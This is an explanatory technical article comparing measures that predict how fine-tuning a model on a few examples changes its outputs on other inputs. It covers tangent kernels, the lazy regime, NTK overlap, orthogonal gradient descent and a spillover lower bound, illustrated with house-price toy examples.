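# Predicting off-target output change from fine-tuning: tangent-space, input-space and parameter-based measures compared

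## What is being predicted, and what are the candidate predictors?

Fine-tuning means training a machine-learning model a little further on a small set of new examples after it has already learned from a large body of data. This takes much less computation than training a new model. A company might use it to give a chatbot a house style or teach it last month's prices. The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The same parameters produce every output, so an adjustment that changes the answer to one question usually changes the answers to others. Researchers have proposed several quantities that might predict how large those other changes will be.

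Suppose a model estimates house prices from property descriptions. A new metro line raises the prices of flats near its stations, so an estate agency fine-tunes the model on thirty of those flats with their new prices. These thirty flats are the fine-tuning set. The agency also values farmhouses, which the metro does not affect, and expects those estimates to stay the same. Farmhouses are the off-target distribution, the inputs on which nobody meant to change the model's behaviour. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues), the most direct theoretical treatment of the problem, allows the off-target distribution to be any population, such as the original training data, a held-out test set or a subgroup of interest. The choice matters because the same fine-tuning might leave estimates for farmhouses unchanged but shift those for every flat in the next city.

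Much of the recent interest comes from stranger cases in language models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites, among other examples, a model that was trained on outdated bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century.

### Spillover, forgetting and harm

Awasthi and colleagues call the off-target change spillover and define it by a formula:

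spillover = ½ · E‖f_after(x) − f_before(x)‖²

Here f_before(x) is the model's output on input x before fine-tuning, f_after(x) is its output afterwards, the double bars give the size of the difference, and E is the average over inputs x from the off-target distribution. The half is a convention. (The paper's experimental appendix drops it, which doubles the numbers and alters no comparison.)

Suppose every farmhouse estimate changes by 10, in thousands of euros. Spillover is ½ × 100 = 50, whether the estimates all rose, all fell, or split evenly between the two. It is also 50 if 99 out of every 100 estimates stay the same and the other changes by 100, because squaring gives large changes more weight. The same spillover can therefore come from small changes in many outputs or large changes in a few.

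The formula for spillover doesn't include true prices, so spillover has no sign to show whether a change made the estimates better or worse. For example, raising every farmhouse estimate by 10 gives a spillover of 50 whether the estimates were all 10 too low and are now correct, or were correct and are now 10 too high.

For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers usually replace the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) computes the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after an edit, on queries that the edit should not affect. It also computes the share of the top one, five and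 ten tokens that remain in the top one, five and ten afterward. Neither measure requires a right answer, which makes them the closest language-model counterpart of spillover.

Forgetting is narrower than output change. It is a loss of performance on earlier tasks, so measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Researchers in continual learning, who train models on one task after another, use the term backward transfer for the opposite effect, in which new training improves performance on past tasks (*Forgetting is Everywhere*, 2025). The two effects can cancel in an average, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures them question by question. Its forgetting score is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and its backward-transfer score is the share that go from wrong to right. If fifteen questions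 in a hundred change in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though thirty answers have changed. The paper also subtracts the changes that guessing would produce, which can be large. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random, independently of each other, would show 25% "forgetting".

This count still misses some spillover. Neither score includes cases where a wrong answer changes to a different wrong answer, or where the model still gives the right answer but with much less confidence. A change from right to wrong also does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialised for programming may answer a question about US presidents and then continue by writing code, which makes the answer hard for the scorer to find.

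Harm differs from both spillover and forgetting because it depends on who uses the model and for what. A model can become less honest without forgetting any facts, and forgetting old football results does no harm if no user will ask about them. If no output changes on a given population, then neither forgetting nor harm can occur on that population. This is the only firm link between spillover and the other two, and it doesn't hold in reverse, since large spillover doesn't show that the model got worse. A measure that predicts forgetting well has therefore been tested on only part of the output change.

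### The Jacobian, the tangent space and the lazy regime

Most of the theory starts from derivatives. The Jacobian of a model at an input x is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters:

J_x(θ) = ∂f_θ(x)/∂θ

where θ stands for all the parameters together. With k outputs and n parameters the matrix has k rows and n columns. The price model has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row of n numbers, each giving the rate at which the estimate changes as one parameter changes. For a small parameter change Δ, the output changes by about J_x(θ)Δ.

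In a toy example, the estimate is a × floor area + b × rooms + c × land, with parameters a, b and c. The derivative with respect to each parameter is the quantity it multiplies, so a flat of 60 square metres with three rooms and no land has the Jacobian (60, 3, 0). A farmhouse of 150 square metres with six rooms and two hectares of land has (150, 6, 2).

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of parameter directions that are weighted sums of the fine-tuning examples' Jacobians. In the toy model, none of the flats has land, so every such sum has a zero in the third place, and the tangent space is the plane in which a and b vary and c stays fixed. In general, m examples with k outputs each span at most m × k dimensions. That is tiny compared with the parameter count of a large model, and small even in the linear experiments of Awasthi and colleagues, where 32 examples span at most 32 of 400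 dimensions.

This space matters because, under a squared-error loss, each gradient descent step is a weighted sum of the examples' Jacobians. The weights come from the gaps between the model's outputs and their targets, and the gap before any fine-tuning is called the residual. So the inputs and the starting model determine which directions the first step can take, while the new labels affect only how those directions are combined. Training on flats can change a and b but not c.

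In the toy model the Jacobians never change, since the estimate is linear in a, b and c. In a neural network they do change as the parameters move, and the tangent space turns with them. The lazy regime is the case in which this turning is slight. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define it by comparing the real model with its linearized version,

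f_lin(x) = f_θ₀(x) + J_x(θ₀)(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same object as a first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters. Any smooth model follows its linearized version at the very start of training. Training is lazy if the two stay close until training stops.

Chizat and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees this for squared error:

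size of residual × size of second derivative ÷ (size of Jacobian)² ≪ 1

The condition requires the loss to fall a long way before the Jacobian changes noticeably. A small residual helps, as does a model with steep slopes and little curvature. Multiplying the model's output by a large constant has the same effect, provided the residual stays bounded, so they attribute laziness to a choice of scale rather than the number of parameters. The condition is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

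Few-shot fine-tuning seems likely to fall in the lazy regime, because it uses few examples and the model is often nearly right already, but no theorem guarantees this for real systems. Chizat and colleagues found that commonly used image networks could be far from lazy, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that language models do not always show linear behaviour when fine-tuned.

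### Four candidates

The most intuitive predictor is input distance. If the model responds similarly to similar inputs, an edit should have less effect on inputs that are less like the edited ones. For example, after an edit on city flats, the outputs for farmhouses should change fairly little, because farmhouses differ from city flats in every feature. Input-distance measures include any comparison of inputs that ignores the model's gradients, from the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers to the similarity of two texts.

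The toy model shows how that intuition could fail. Suppose fine-tuning mainly changes a, raising it by 500 euros per square metre. The estimate for the 60-square-metre flat, which the agency was trying to change, rises by 30,000 euros. The estimate for the 150-square-metre farmhouse depends on the same parameter, so it rises too, by 75,000 euros.

Tangent-space measures test for this dependence. Awasthi and colleagues propose one called tangent-space overlap, which is the smallest root-mean-square rate at which off-target outputs change along any unit-length parameter direction in the fine-tuning tangent space. It is conservative, because a single direction with no off-target effect makes it zero, however strong the effects of the others. They prove that the overlap multiplied by the residual is a lower bound on spillover, given some conditions on the model.

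Parameter movement is the size of the difference between the parameters before and after fine-tuning. Several common practices rely on it, including small learning rates, early stopping and penalties for moving away from the starting point. The size depends on the norm used to combine the changes in individual parameters. Some norms treat all parameters alike, while a Fisher-weighted norm gives more weight to changes in parameters that the model's outputs are sensitive to. Estimating that sensitivity requires inputs from the earlier tasks. A related measure, the largest entry in the first gradient on the new task, can be computed without finishing the fine-tuning run. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) found that this measure correlated strongly with forgetting in small image experiments.

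The fourth candidate is the change in the model's outputs on the training task itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this as the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one on inputs from the new task. It predicted forgetting better than every measure of parameter movement they tried, but they did not test it on spillover. The relationship was also weaker outside their experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between a similar KL measure and losses on other tasks.

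The candidates differ in what someone must have in hand to compute them.

| Measure | Fine-tuning inputs | New labels | Starting model | Off-target inputs | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input distance | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Tangent-space overlap | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Overlap combined with residual | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Size of first gradient | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
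| Parameter movement, plain norm | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Parameter movement, Fisher-weighted | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Output change on training task | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Some limits of these predictors follow directly from the table. Input distance and bare overlap use no labels, so they give the same value whether the agency raises its thirty prices by 1% or doubles them. Plain parameter movement and output change on the training task use no off-target data, so each gives one value per training run, the same for farmhouses as for castles. A test that varies the off-target population will therefore favour the first two measures, and a test that varies the training run while holding the population fixed will favour the other two. Published comparisons have mostly done one or the other.

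### Before training and after

Only the measures with "no" in the last column can forecast in the strict sense. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) formally define a strict forecast as one that uses only the training data and the untouched base model. Their estimator belongs to none of the four families. It averages the model's internal activations over the training data and adds that average back in while the base model answers test questions. The method has a strength setting, and Wang and colleagues report the best result over a range from 0 to 8. Unless a rule defines "best" without reference to the fine-tuned model, the forecast uses information about the outcome and is no longer strict.

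Reading the data and guessing the outcome is also a strict forecast, though so far a weak one when people do it. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to pick one behaviour, from a list of eight, that a given dataset would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Chance was 50%, because many of the datasets induce several of the eight behaviours. A frontier language model was right in 86% of trials.

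The measures that need the fine-tuned model have other uses, such as deciding when to stop a run or which of several versions to release. But anyone who has the fine-tuned model, the starting model and a sample of off-target inputs can measure spillover directly by running both models on the sample. Fisher-weighted movement requires all three, so it may help to explain spillover but saves no work compared with measuring it directly. Output change on the training task uses no off-target data, which Shenfeld and colleagues give as its practical advantage because a large model has too many earlier tasks to test.

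The division between what can be known before training and what can be known only after it is also less fixed than the table suggests. If the price model fits its thirty new prices exactly, its outputs on those flats change by exactly the residual, which the agency could have calculated before training. Parameter movement is also predictable in a model that is linear in its parameters and has more parameters than examples, since gradient descent settles on the smallest change that fits the targets. Such predictions are seldom possible for language models, because many different output distributions can do a task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task with this property, in which any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Training runs that solved it equally well ended at different distances from the starting model, and the definition of a correct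 answer did not determine which distance a run would reach.

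## How does training on one input change the output at another?

Predicting off-target output change requires a rule for how a training step on one input changes the output at another. For a single small step, this rule follows from calculus.

### One step on one example

Take a model with one output, and train it on an input x with target y. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, that gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the Jacobian at x. One step therefore gives

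θ_new = θ − η · L′(x) · J_x(θ)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and L′(x) is the loss derivative. For the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², L′(x) is f(x) − y, which is the residual.

Multiplying this parameter change by the Jacobian at another input, x′, gives the first-order rule:

change at x′ ≈ −η · L′(x) · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = J_x(θ) J_x′(θ)ᵀ

K is the tangent kernel, the sum over all parameters of the product of the output's derivatives at the two inputs. He and Su derive the rule in this form in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019). The rule omits terms in η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

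The learning rate and the loss derivative scale the changes at all inputs equally, so only the kernel determines which outputs change more than others. If the kernel is zero, the output at x′ does not change to first order. If it is negative, the output at x′ moves in the opposite direction to the output at x.

In the house-price example, the flat has the Jacobian (60, 3, 0) and the farmhouse has (150, 6, 2). The kernel between them is 60 × 150 + 3 × 6 + 0 × 2 = 9,018, and the kernel of the flat with itself is 3,609. A step that raises the flat's estimate by 1 therefore raises the farmhouse's by about 2.5. The kernel of the farmhouse with itself is 22,540, so a step that raises the farmhouse's estimate by 1 raises the flat's by only 0.4. An ordinary distance cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

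Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask the same question of language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their version of the rule:

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel becomes a matrix with one row and one column per token. G holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores at x. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, using the model's current probabilities at x′. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a large kernel can have no effect on the model's output. The rule applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because the input for each later token includes the tokens before it.

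### Fitting a whole set

Fine-tuning takes many steps on several examples, and the residuals shrink along the way. In the lazy regime the kernel stays nearly constant, so the effects of all the steps add up to a simple formula. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, solve the linearized model for squared error at every moment of training. If training continues until the model fits its targets, their solution becomes

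change at x′ = K(x′, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ (y − f₀(S))

S is the set of fine-tuning inputs, and y − f₀(S) lists the required output changes, which are the residuals with their signs reversed. K(x′, S) lists the kernels between x′ and each fine-tuning input. K(S, S) is the matrix of kernels among the fine-tuning inputs, and it must have an inverse for the formula to apply.

A two-parameter model illustrates the formula. Its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both parameters start at zero. The Jacobian at any input is the input itself, so the kernel is the ordinary inner product. Training the model by gradient descent to output 1 at x = (1, 0) adds (1, 0) to the parameters, so the output at any input becomes its first coordinate. The output changes by 0 at (0, 1), by 0.6 at (0.6, 0.8) and by 3 at (3, 0). These inputs are at distances of about 1.41, 0.89 and 2 from the training input, so the output changes most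 at the farthest one, three times as much as at the training input. If the off-target distribution consists of these three inputs in equal shares, spillover is ½ × (0 + 0.36 + 9) ÷ 3 = 1.56, and (3, 0) accounts for 96% of it.

Distance fails here partly because (3, 0) is a long vector. If all inputs have length 1, the inner product equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so nearer inputs always have larger kernel values. Even then, distance does not rank the sizes of the changes correctly. The output at (−1, 0), the farthest input of length 1 from (1, 0), changes by −1, while the output at the nearer input (0, 1) doesn't change.

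The inverse in the formula matters once there is more than one training example. Suppose the model must also output 1 at (0.6, 0.8). Adding the updates for the two examples gives (1.6, 0.8), which makes the output 1.6 at both inputs because each example also raises the output at the other. The inverse corrects for this by giving each example a weight of 0.625, so the update becomes (1, 0.5) and both outputs are 1. The output at (0, 1), which training on (1, 0) alone left at 0, rises by 0.5, whereas adding the separate updates would have raised it by 0.8. Spillover from a set of examples is therefore not the sum of the spillovers from fitting each one alone.

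*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) extends the formula to a series of tasks and adds a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous parameters. The penalty replaces K(S, S) with K(S, S) + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With the single training input (1, 0) and λ = 1, the output there rises to 0.5 and the output at (3, 0) rises to 1.5. The penalty halves both changes, so the unwanted change at (3, 0) is still three times the wanted change at (1, 0).

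All of this assumes that the kernel stays constant during training, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks. Lee and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 128 images of handwritten digits and found that the kernel changed less in wider networks, roughly in inverse proportion to width. Those networks started from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained ones. Some changes to the kernel are harmless. If every entry doubles, the factor of two cancels between K(x′, S) and K(S, S)⁻¹, so the final prediction changes only if the relative sizes of the entries change. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernels of language models changed during fine-tuning but the relative sizes of their entries stayed largely the same.

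### What a nonlinearity adds

He and Su work out the kernel for a simple nonlinear network. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's components and passes it through a ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of some neurons' values minus the sum of the others'. Training changes only the weights in the neurons' sums.

A neuron is active at an input if its weighted sum there is positive. The derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's weights is then the input itself, with a plus or minus sign. If the neuron is inactive, the derivative is zero. When the kernel multiplies the derivatives at x and x′, the signs cancel. Each neuron that is active at both inputs contributes the inner product x·x′, and every other neuron contributes nothing. Dividing by the kernel of x with itself gives the change at x′ relative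 to the change at x:

change at x′ ÷ change at x ≈ (x·x′ ÷ ‖x‖²) × (neurons active at both ÷ neurons active at x)

He and Su also give each neuron a bias, a constant term in its sum, which adds 1 to both x·x′ and ‖x‖². The first bracket is the result for a linear model. The ReLU multiplies it by the fraction of neurons active at x that are also active at x′.

If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and there are no biases, this share falls steadily from 1 for inputs in the same direction to 0 for inputs in opposite directions. The table gives the formula's values for the earlier inputs after a small step, scaled so that the effect at (1, 0) is 1.

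| Off-target input | Distance from (1, 0) | Change, linear model | Share of neurons | Change, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU reduces the change at (0.6, 0.8) and removes it at (−1, 0). It doesn't reduce the change at (3, 0), which points the same way as the training input and activates the same neurons. With biases included, the changes at the first three inputs become about 0.64, 0.33 and 1.7, so the output still changes most at the farthest of the three. In this network, the ReLU reduces the change at inputs that point in a different direction from the training input, whether or not they are far from it.

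He and Su offer the formula as an intuition and leave rigorous treatment to later work. The formula assumes random weights and a step that switches very few neurons on or off. In a trained network the weights are no longer random, so the share of neurons active on both inputs also depends on what the network has learned. He and Su call a model locally elastic if training on one input has less effect on dissimilar inputs, and they observed this in their experiments with nonlinear networks.

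### The overlap between two tasks

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) compare whole populations instead of pairs of inputs in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, using the parameter directions that each population affects. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel.) They study models that learn one task after another, and they assume a constant kernel. They define forgetting as the sum of squared output changes on an earlier task's test inputs, whereas spillover is half the average.

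Stack the Jacobians at the off-target inputs into one matrix and those at the new task's inputs into another. A standard factorization, the singular value decomposition, expresses each matrix through a set of perpendicular parameter directions and a strength for each direction. If the columns of V_off and V_new hold these directions, the NTK overlap matrix is

O = V_offᵀ V_new

Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. A cosine of 1 means the spaces share a direction. If all the cosines are 0, every direction in one space is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

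For one new task, Doan and colleagues obtain an exact expression:

sum of squared changes = ‖Σ_off · O · m‖²

Here m is the parameter movement, expressed in the new task's directions, and Σ_off holds the strengths of the off-target directions. The formula is another form of the kernel prediction formula. With one training input and one off-target input, it reduces to strength × cosine × movement. The change is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 at (0.6, 0.8) and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 at (3, 0). An input at (6, 0) would have the same angle as (3, 0) but twice the change, so predicting the size of spillover requires the strengths as well as the angles.

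Replacing each factor with its largest possible value gives an upper bound:

sum of squared changes ≤ (largest strength)² × (largest cosine)² × (size of parameter movement)²

If the largest cosine is zero, the new task cannot change the off-target outputs, however far the parameters move, but a large cosine does not show that they will change. Suppose the two-parameter model trains on (1, 0) with target 1 and on (0, 1) with target 0, which it already outputs. The fine-tuning tangent space is now the whole plane, so the largest cosine with any off-target input is 1. For (0, 2), the upper bound on the squared change is 4, but the parameter update is (1, 0), so the output stays at zero. Doan and colleagues write that high overlap implies high forgetting, but an upper bound cannot establish this, and a lower bound is needed, such as the one Awasthi and colleagues prove.

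The bound also needs a correction when there are several later tasks. Doan and colleagues sum the separate bounds for these tasks, but output changes in the same direction add up before they are squared. If two tasks each raise an output by 1, the total change is 2 and its square is 4, while the published bound can be as low as 2. Multiplying the bound by the number of later tasks corrects it.

### Removing the overlap

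If off-target change requires overlap, removing the overlap during training should reduce the change. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores the gradients of the model's outputs on examples from earlier tasks. Before each step on a new task, it subtracts the part of the new gradient that lies in the span of the stored ones. To first order, the remaining step doesn't change the outputs on those earlier examples. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that the step still reduces the new task's loss if the learning rate is small enough, unless the subtraction removes the entire gradient.

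In the two-parameter model, suppose OGD protects (0.6, 0.8) while the model learns to output 1 at (1, 0). OGD changes the update from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75). The output at (0.6, 0.8) stays at zero, even though the parameters move 25% further than in the ordinary update. But the output at (0, 1), which the ordinary update left alone, changes by −0.75. OGD could not protect (3, 0) while the model learns this output, because subtracting that direction would leave no gradient.

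The method also requires a lot of memory and computation. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory use and computation per step both grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, 200 stored gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits under five random shufflings of the pixels, one after another. After the fifth, accuracy on the first shuffling was 60.6% with ordinary training and 79.5% with OGD. A network trained on all five together reached 93.2%.

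Doan and colleagues' own method, PCA-OGD, makes better use of the same memory. It takes a larger sample of examples and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which their gradients vary most, then stores those directions instead of the gradients of randomly chosen examples. They compared it with four other methods, including ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD); elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks; and A-GEM, which keeps old examples and recomputes their loss gradients during training. The table gives average forgetting, here the fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from its peak, in percentage points.

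| Series of tasks | SGD | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated 5° further each time | 29.6 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Digits, pixels shuffled anew each time | 14.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Digits, two at a time | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour photographs, five classes at a time | 22.7 | 6.6 | 31.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Both projection methods caused less forgetting than ordinary training in every series. PCA-OGD clearly improved on OGD for the rotated digits and the photographs, while the other two differences were within the variation between runs. This pattern fits the theory. The top 100 directions captured 86% of the variation in the gradients for rotated digits and 79% for photographs, but only 62% for shuffled digits. In an artificial regression problem where the variation was spread evenly over all directions, PCA-OGD did worse than OGD.

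A method could also forget less because it learns less. EWC may have done so on the shuffled digits, where it forgot least but reached only 76% accuracy on the last task, against 91% for ordinary training. On the rotated digits, PCA-OGD learned the new tasks almost as well as ordinary training, scoring 91.3% on the last of fifteen tasks against 92.7%, and it kept 52.5% accuracy on the first task against 25.6%. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that removing overlap reduces forgetting. They are less direct evidence about spillover, since accuracy measures only part of it.

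The results on shuffled digits fit the theory less well. Doan and colleagues found very little overlap between these tasks, yet ordinary training still lost 14.9 points. On the first task, the projection methods did worse than ordinary training, which ended at 56.9% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for OGD and 35.5% for PCA-OGD. Protecting some directions may have pushed the change into others, as in the two-parameter example, but the experiments do not test this.

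Kernel drift is a better-tested explanation for some of the remaining forgetting. Bennani and colleagues prove that OGD leaves the outputs on stored examples exactly unchanged if the kernel is constant. The stored gradients go out of date as the parameters move, so Bennani and colleagues also tested a version that recomputes them after each task. Recomputing cut forgetting from 17.8 to 8.6 points on rotated digits. It made almost no difference in two photograph series, where the networks had far more parameters per training example and their Jacobians should therefore change less. Forgetting stayed at about 13 and 21 points in those series, so out-of-date gradients cannot be the main cause there.

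Awasthi and colleagues argue that a constant kernel is a more realistic assumption for few-shot fine-tuning than for long series of tasks like these, because practitioners often design fine-tuning to keep the model close to its starting point.

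## When does tangent-space overlap force off-target change?

Awasthi and colleagues give a lower bound that complements Doan and colleagues' upper bound. Under certain conditions, fitting a few new examples by gradient descent must change the off-target outputs by at least a calculable amount.

### The overlap and the theorem

Stack the Jacobians at the fine-tuning inputs into one matrix, J_S, whose rows span the fine-tuning tangent space. The off-target distribution enters through the population tangent kernel,

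K_off = E[J_xᵀ J_x]

where E is the average over off-target inputs x. All the Jacobians belong to the starting model. For a small parameter change v, the quantity vᵀK_off v is the mean squared change in the off-target outputs. Tangent-space overlap, written γ, measures this response in the direction where it is weakest:

γ² = smallest value of vᵀK_off v ÷ ‖v‖², over all nonzero v in the fine-tuning tangent space

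This is the smallest eigenvalue of K_off restricted to the tangent space. The theorem is

spillover ≥ C · (γ‖r₀‖ ÷ (ασ_max))²

The table explains the symbols, and its last column gives their values for the earlier two-parameter model. That model is trained to output 1 at (1, 0), and the off-target inputs are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0) in equal shares.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
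|---|---|---|
| γ | tangent-space overlap | √3.12 ≈ 1.77 |
| ‖r₀‖ | length of the list of all residuals before fine-tuning | 1 |
| σ_max | largest singular value of J_S: the most that the fine-tuning outputs can change per unit of parameter movement | 1 |
| α | constant that multiplies the model's output during training | 1 |
| C | positive constant, the same for all models and data | ½ suffices for linear models |

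The bound in the example is ½ × 3.12 = 1.56, the same as the spillover calculated earlier. A linear model with one output and one fine-tuning example has only one direction to move in, so the weakest response is also the actual response.

The factor α is there because gradient descent fits αf to the targets, while spillover measures changes in f. If αf is the output that people use, its spillover is α² times larger and α cancels out of the bound. It still matters for the theorem's conditions, which are these:

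- The loss is squared error, and gradient descent minimises it in sufficiently small steps until the model fits every target.
- The rows of J_S are linearly independent, so its smallest singular value, σ_min, is above zero. This requires fewer fine-tuning outputs than parameters. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls this a "representation assumption", because it lets the linearized model fit any labels at all.
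- The Jacobians change smoothly near the starting point. Within a radius ρ, moving the parameters a distance s changes J_S by at most β_S·s, and changes the off-target Jacobians by at most β·s in root mean square.
- The residual is small. Specifically, ‖r₀‖/α must be below a small constant times each of four quantities: ρσ_min²/σ_max, σ_min³/(β_Sσ_max), γσ_min⁴/(Λβ_Sσ_max²) and γσ_min⁴/(βσ_max³). Here Λ² is the largest eigenvalue of K_off.

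The theorem does not require an infinitely wide network, a particular architecture or random parameters, but strictly speaking it excludes some common networks. For example, the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps when a neuron switches on, so no finite β_S holds across the switch.

### The proof for a linear model

Let Δ be the total parameter change. A model that is linear in its parameters fits its targets when αJ_SΔ = −r₀. Multiplying by J_S can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most σ_max, so ‖r₀‖ ≤ ασ_max‖Δ‖, and the parameters must move at least

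‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖r₀‖ ÷ (ασ_max)

Each gradient descent step is a weighted sum of the rows of J_S, so Δ lies in the fine-tuning tangent space. The definition of γ therefore applies to it:

spillover = ½ · E‖J_xΔ‖² = ½ · ΔᵀK_offΔ ≥ ½ · γ²‖Δ‖²

Substituting the minimum movement gives ½ · (γ‖r₀‖ ÷ (ασ_max))², which completes the proof. (The published derivation loses the half along the way, which affects only the constant.)

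The same proof also works if training stops early or minimises a different differentiable loss, with ‖r₀‖ replaced by the size of the change in αf on the fine-tuning examples. This is because the gradient of a linear model is a weighted sum of the rows of J_S under any differentiable loss. Stopping early in a linear model therefore lowers this bound only by leaving part of the edit undone.

The choice of optimizer matters more. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, which can take the update out of the tangent space. In the house-price model, training on the single flat (60, 3, 0) gives a tangent space that is the line through that vector, but Adam's first step changes a and b by equal amounts, so it leaves that line. Awasthi and colleagues prove their result only for gradient descent, although they used Adam in their experiments.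 They expect the argument to extend to other algorithms with the same intermediate properties.

The theorem is also about what gradient descent does, not what the model could represent. A model with many spare parameters can often fit the new examples without changing chosen off-target outputs. In the earlier example, orthogonal gradient descent fitted (1, 0) while protecting (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary gradient descent does not favor such an update because its loss does not include the off-target inputs.

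### Gaussian inputs

To make the bound more concrete, suppose the model is f(x) = θ·x, and the fine-tuning and off-target inputs come from normal distributions with mean zero and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, respectively. The Jacobian at x is x itself, so J_S is the matrix X whose rows are the fine-tuning inputs, and K_off = Σ₂.

Every direction in the tangent space has the form v = Xᵀu, a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. If the weights u have length 1, then v is itself a normal random vector with covariance Σ₁. Its squared length is on average Tr(Σ₁), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and vᵀΣ₂v is on average Tr(Σ₁Σ₂). With few enough examples, both quantities stay close to their averages for every u at once, with high probability. Awasthi and colleagues obtain

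σ_max² ≤ (3/2) · Tr(Σ₁) and γ² ≥ (1/3) · Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) ÷ Tr(Σ₁)

and the theorem then gives, with a new constant C′,

spillover ≥ C′ · (‖r₀‖²/α²) · Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) ÷ Tr(Σ₁)²

"Few enough" means the number of examples is at most a small fraction of each of two effective dimensions, those of Σ₁ and Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½. The effective dimension of a matrix A is Tr(A)² ÷ Tr(A²). It equals d if the variance is spread evenly over d directions, and 1 if it all lies along one direction.

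The trace Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) is large when the two populations vary a lot in the same directions. If they vary in mutually orthogonal directions, the trace is zero. The spillover is then also zero, because the update has no component along the directions in which the off-target inputs vary.

When both populations vary equally in all d directions, with Σ₁ = I/d and Σ₂ = cI/d, we have Tr(Σ₁) = 1 and Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) = c/d. The bound is then C′ · (‖r₀‖²/α²) · c/d, which is proportional to c. The actual spillover, ½ · (c/d) · ‖Δ‖², is also proportional to c, because Δ depends only on the fine-tuning examples. With 400 input coordinates, 32 examples whose outputs must each rise by 1, and α = 1, spillover is about 0.04c. The same measure on the fine-tuning examples is 0.5. The off-target change is about 8% of the intended change when c = 1, and exceeds it when c is above roughly 12.

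Raising c makes the off-target inputs longer, which moves them farther from the fine-tuning inputs, as with (3, 0) in the earlier example. The variance of the model's original outputs on the off-target population is also proportional to c, so spillover stays a constant share of that variance.

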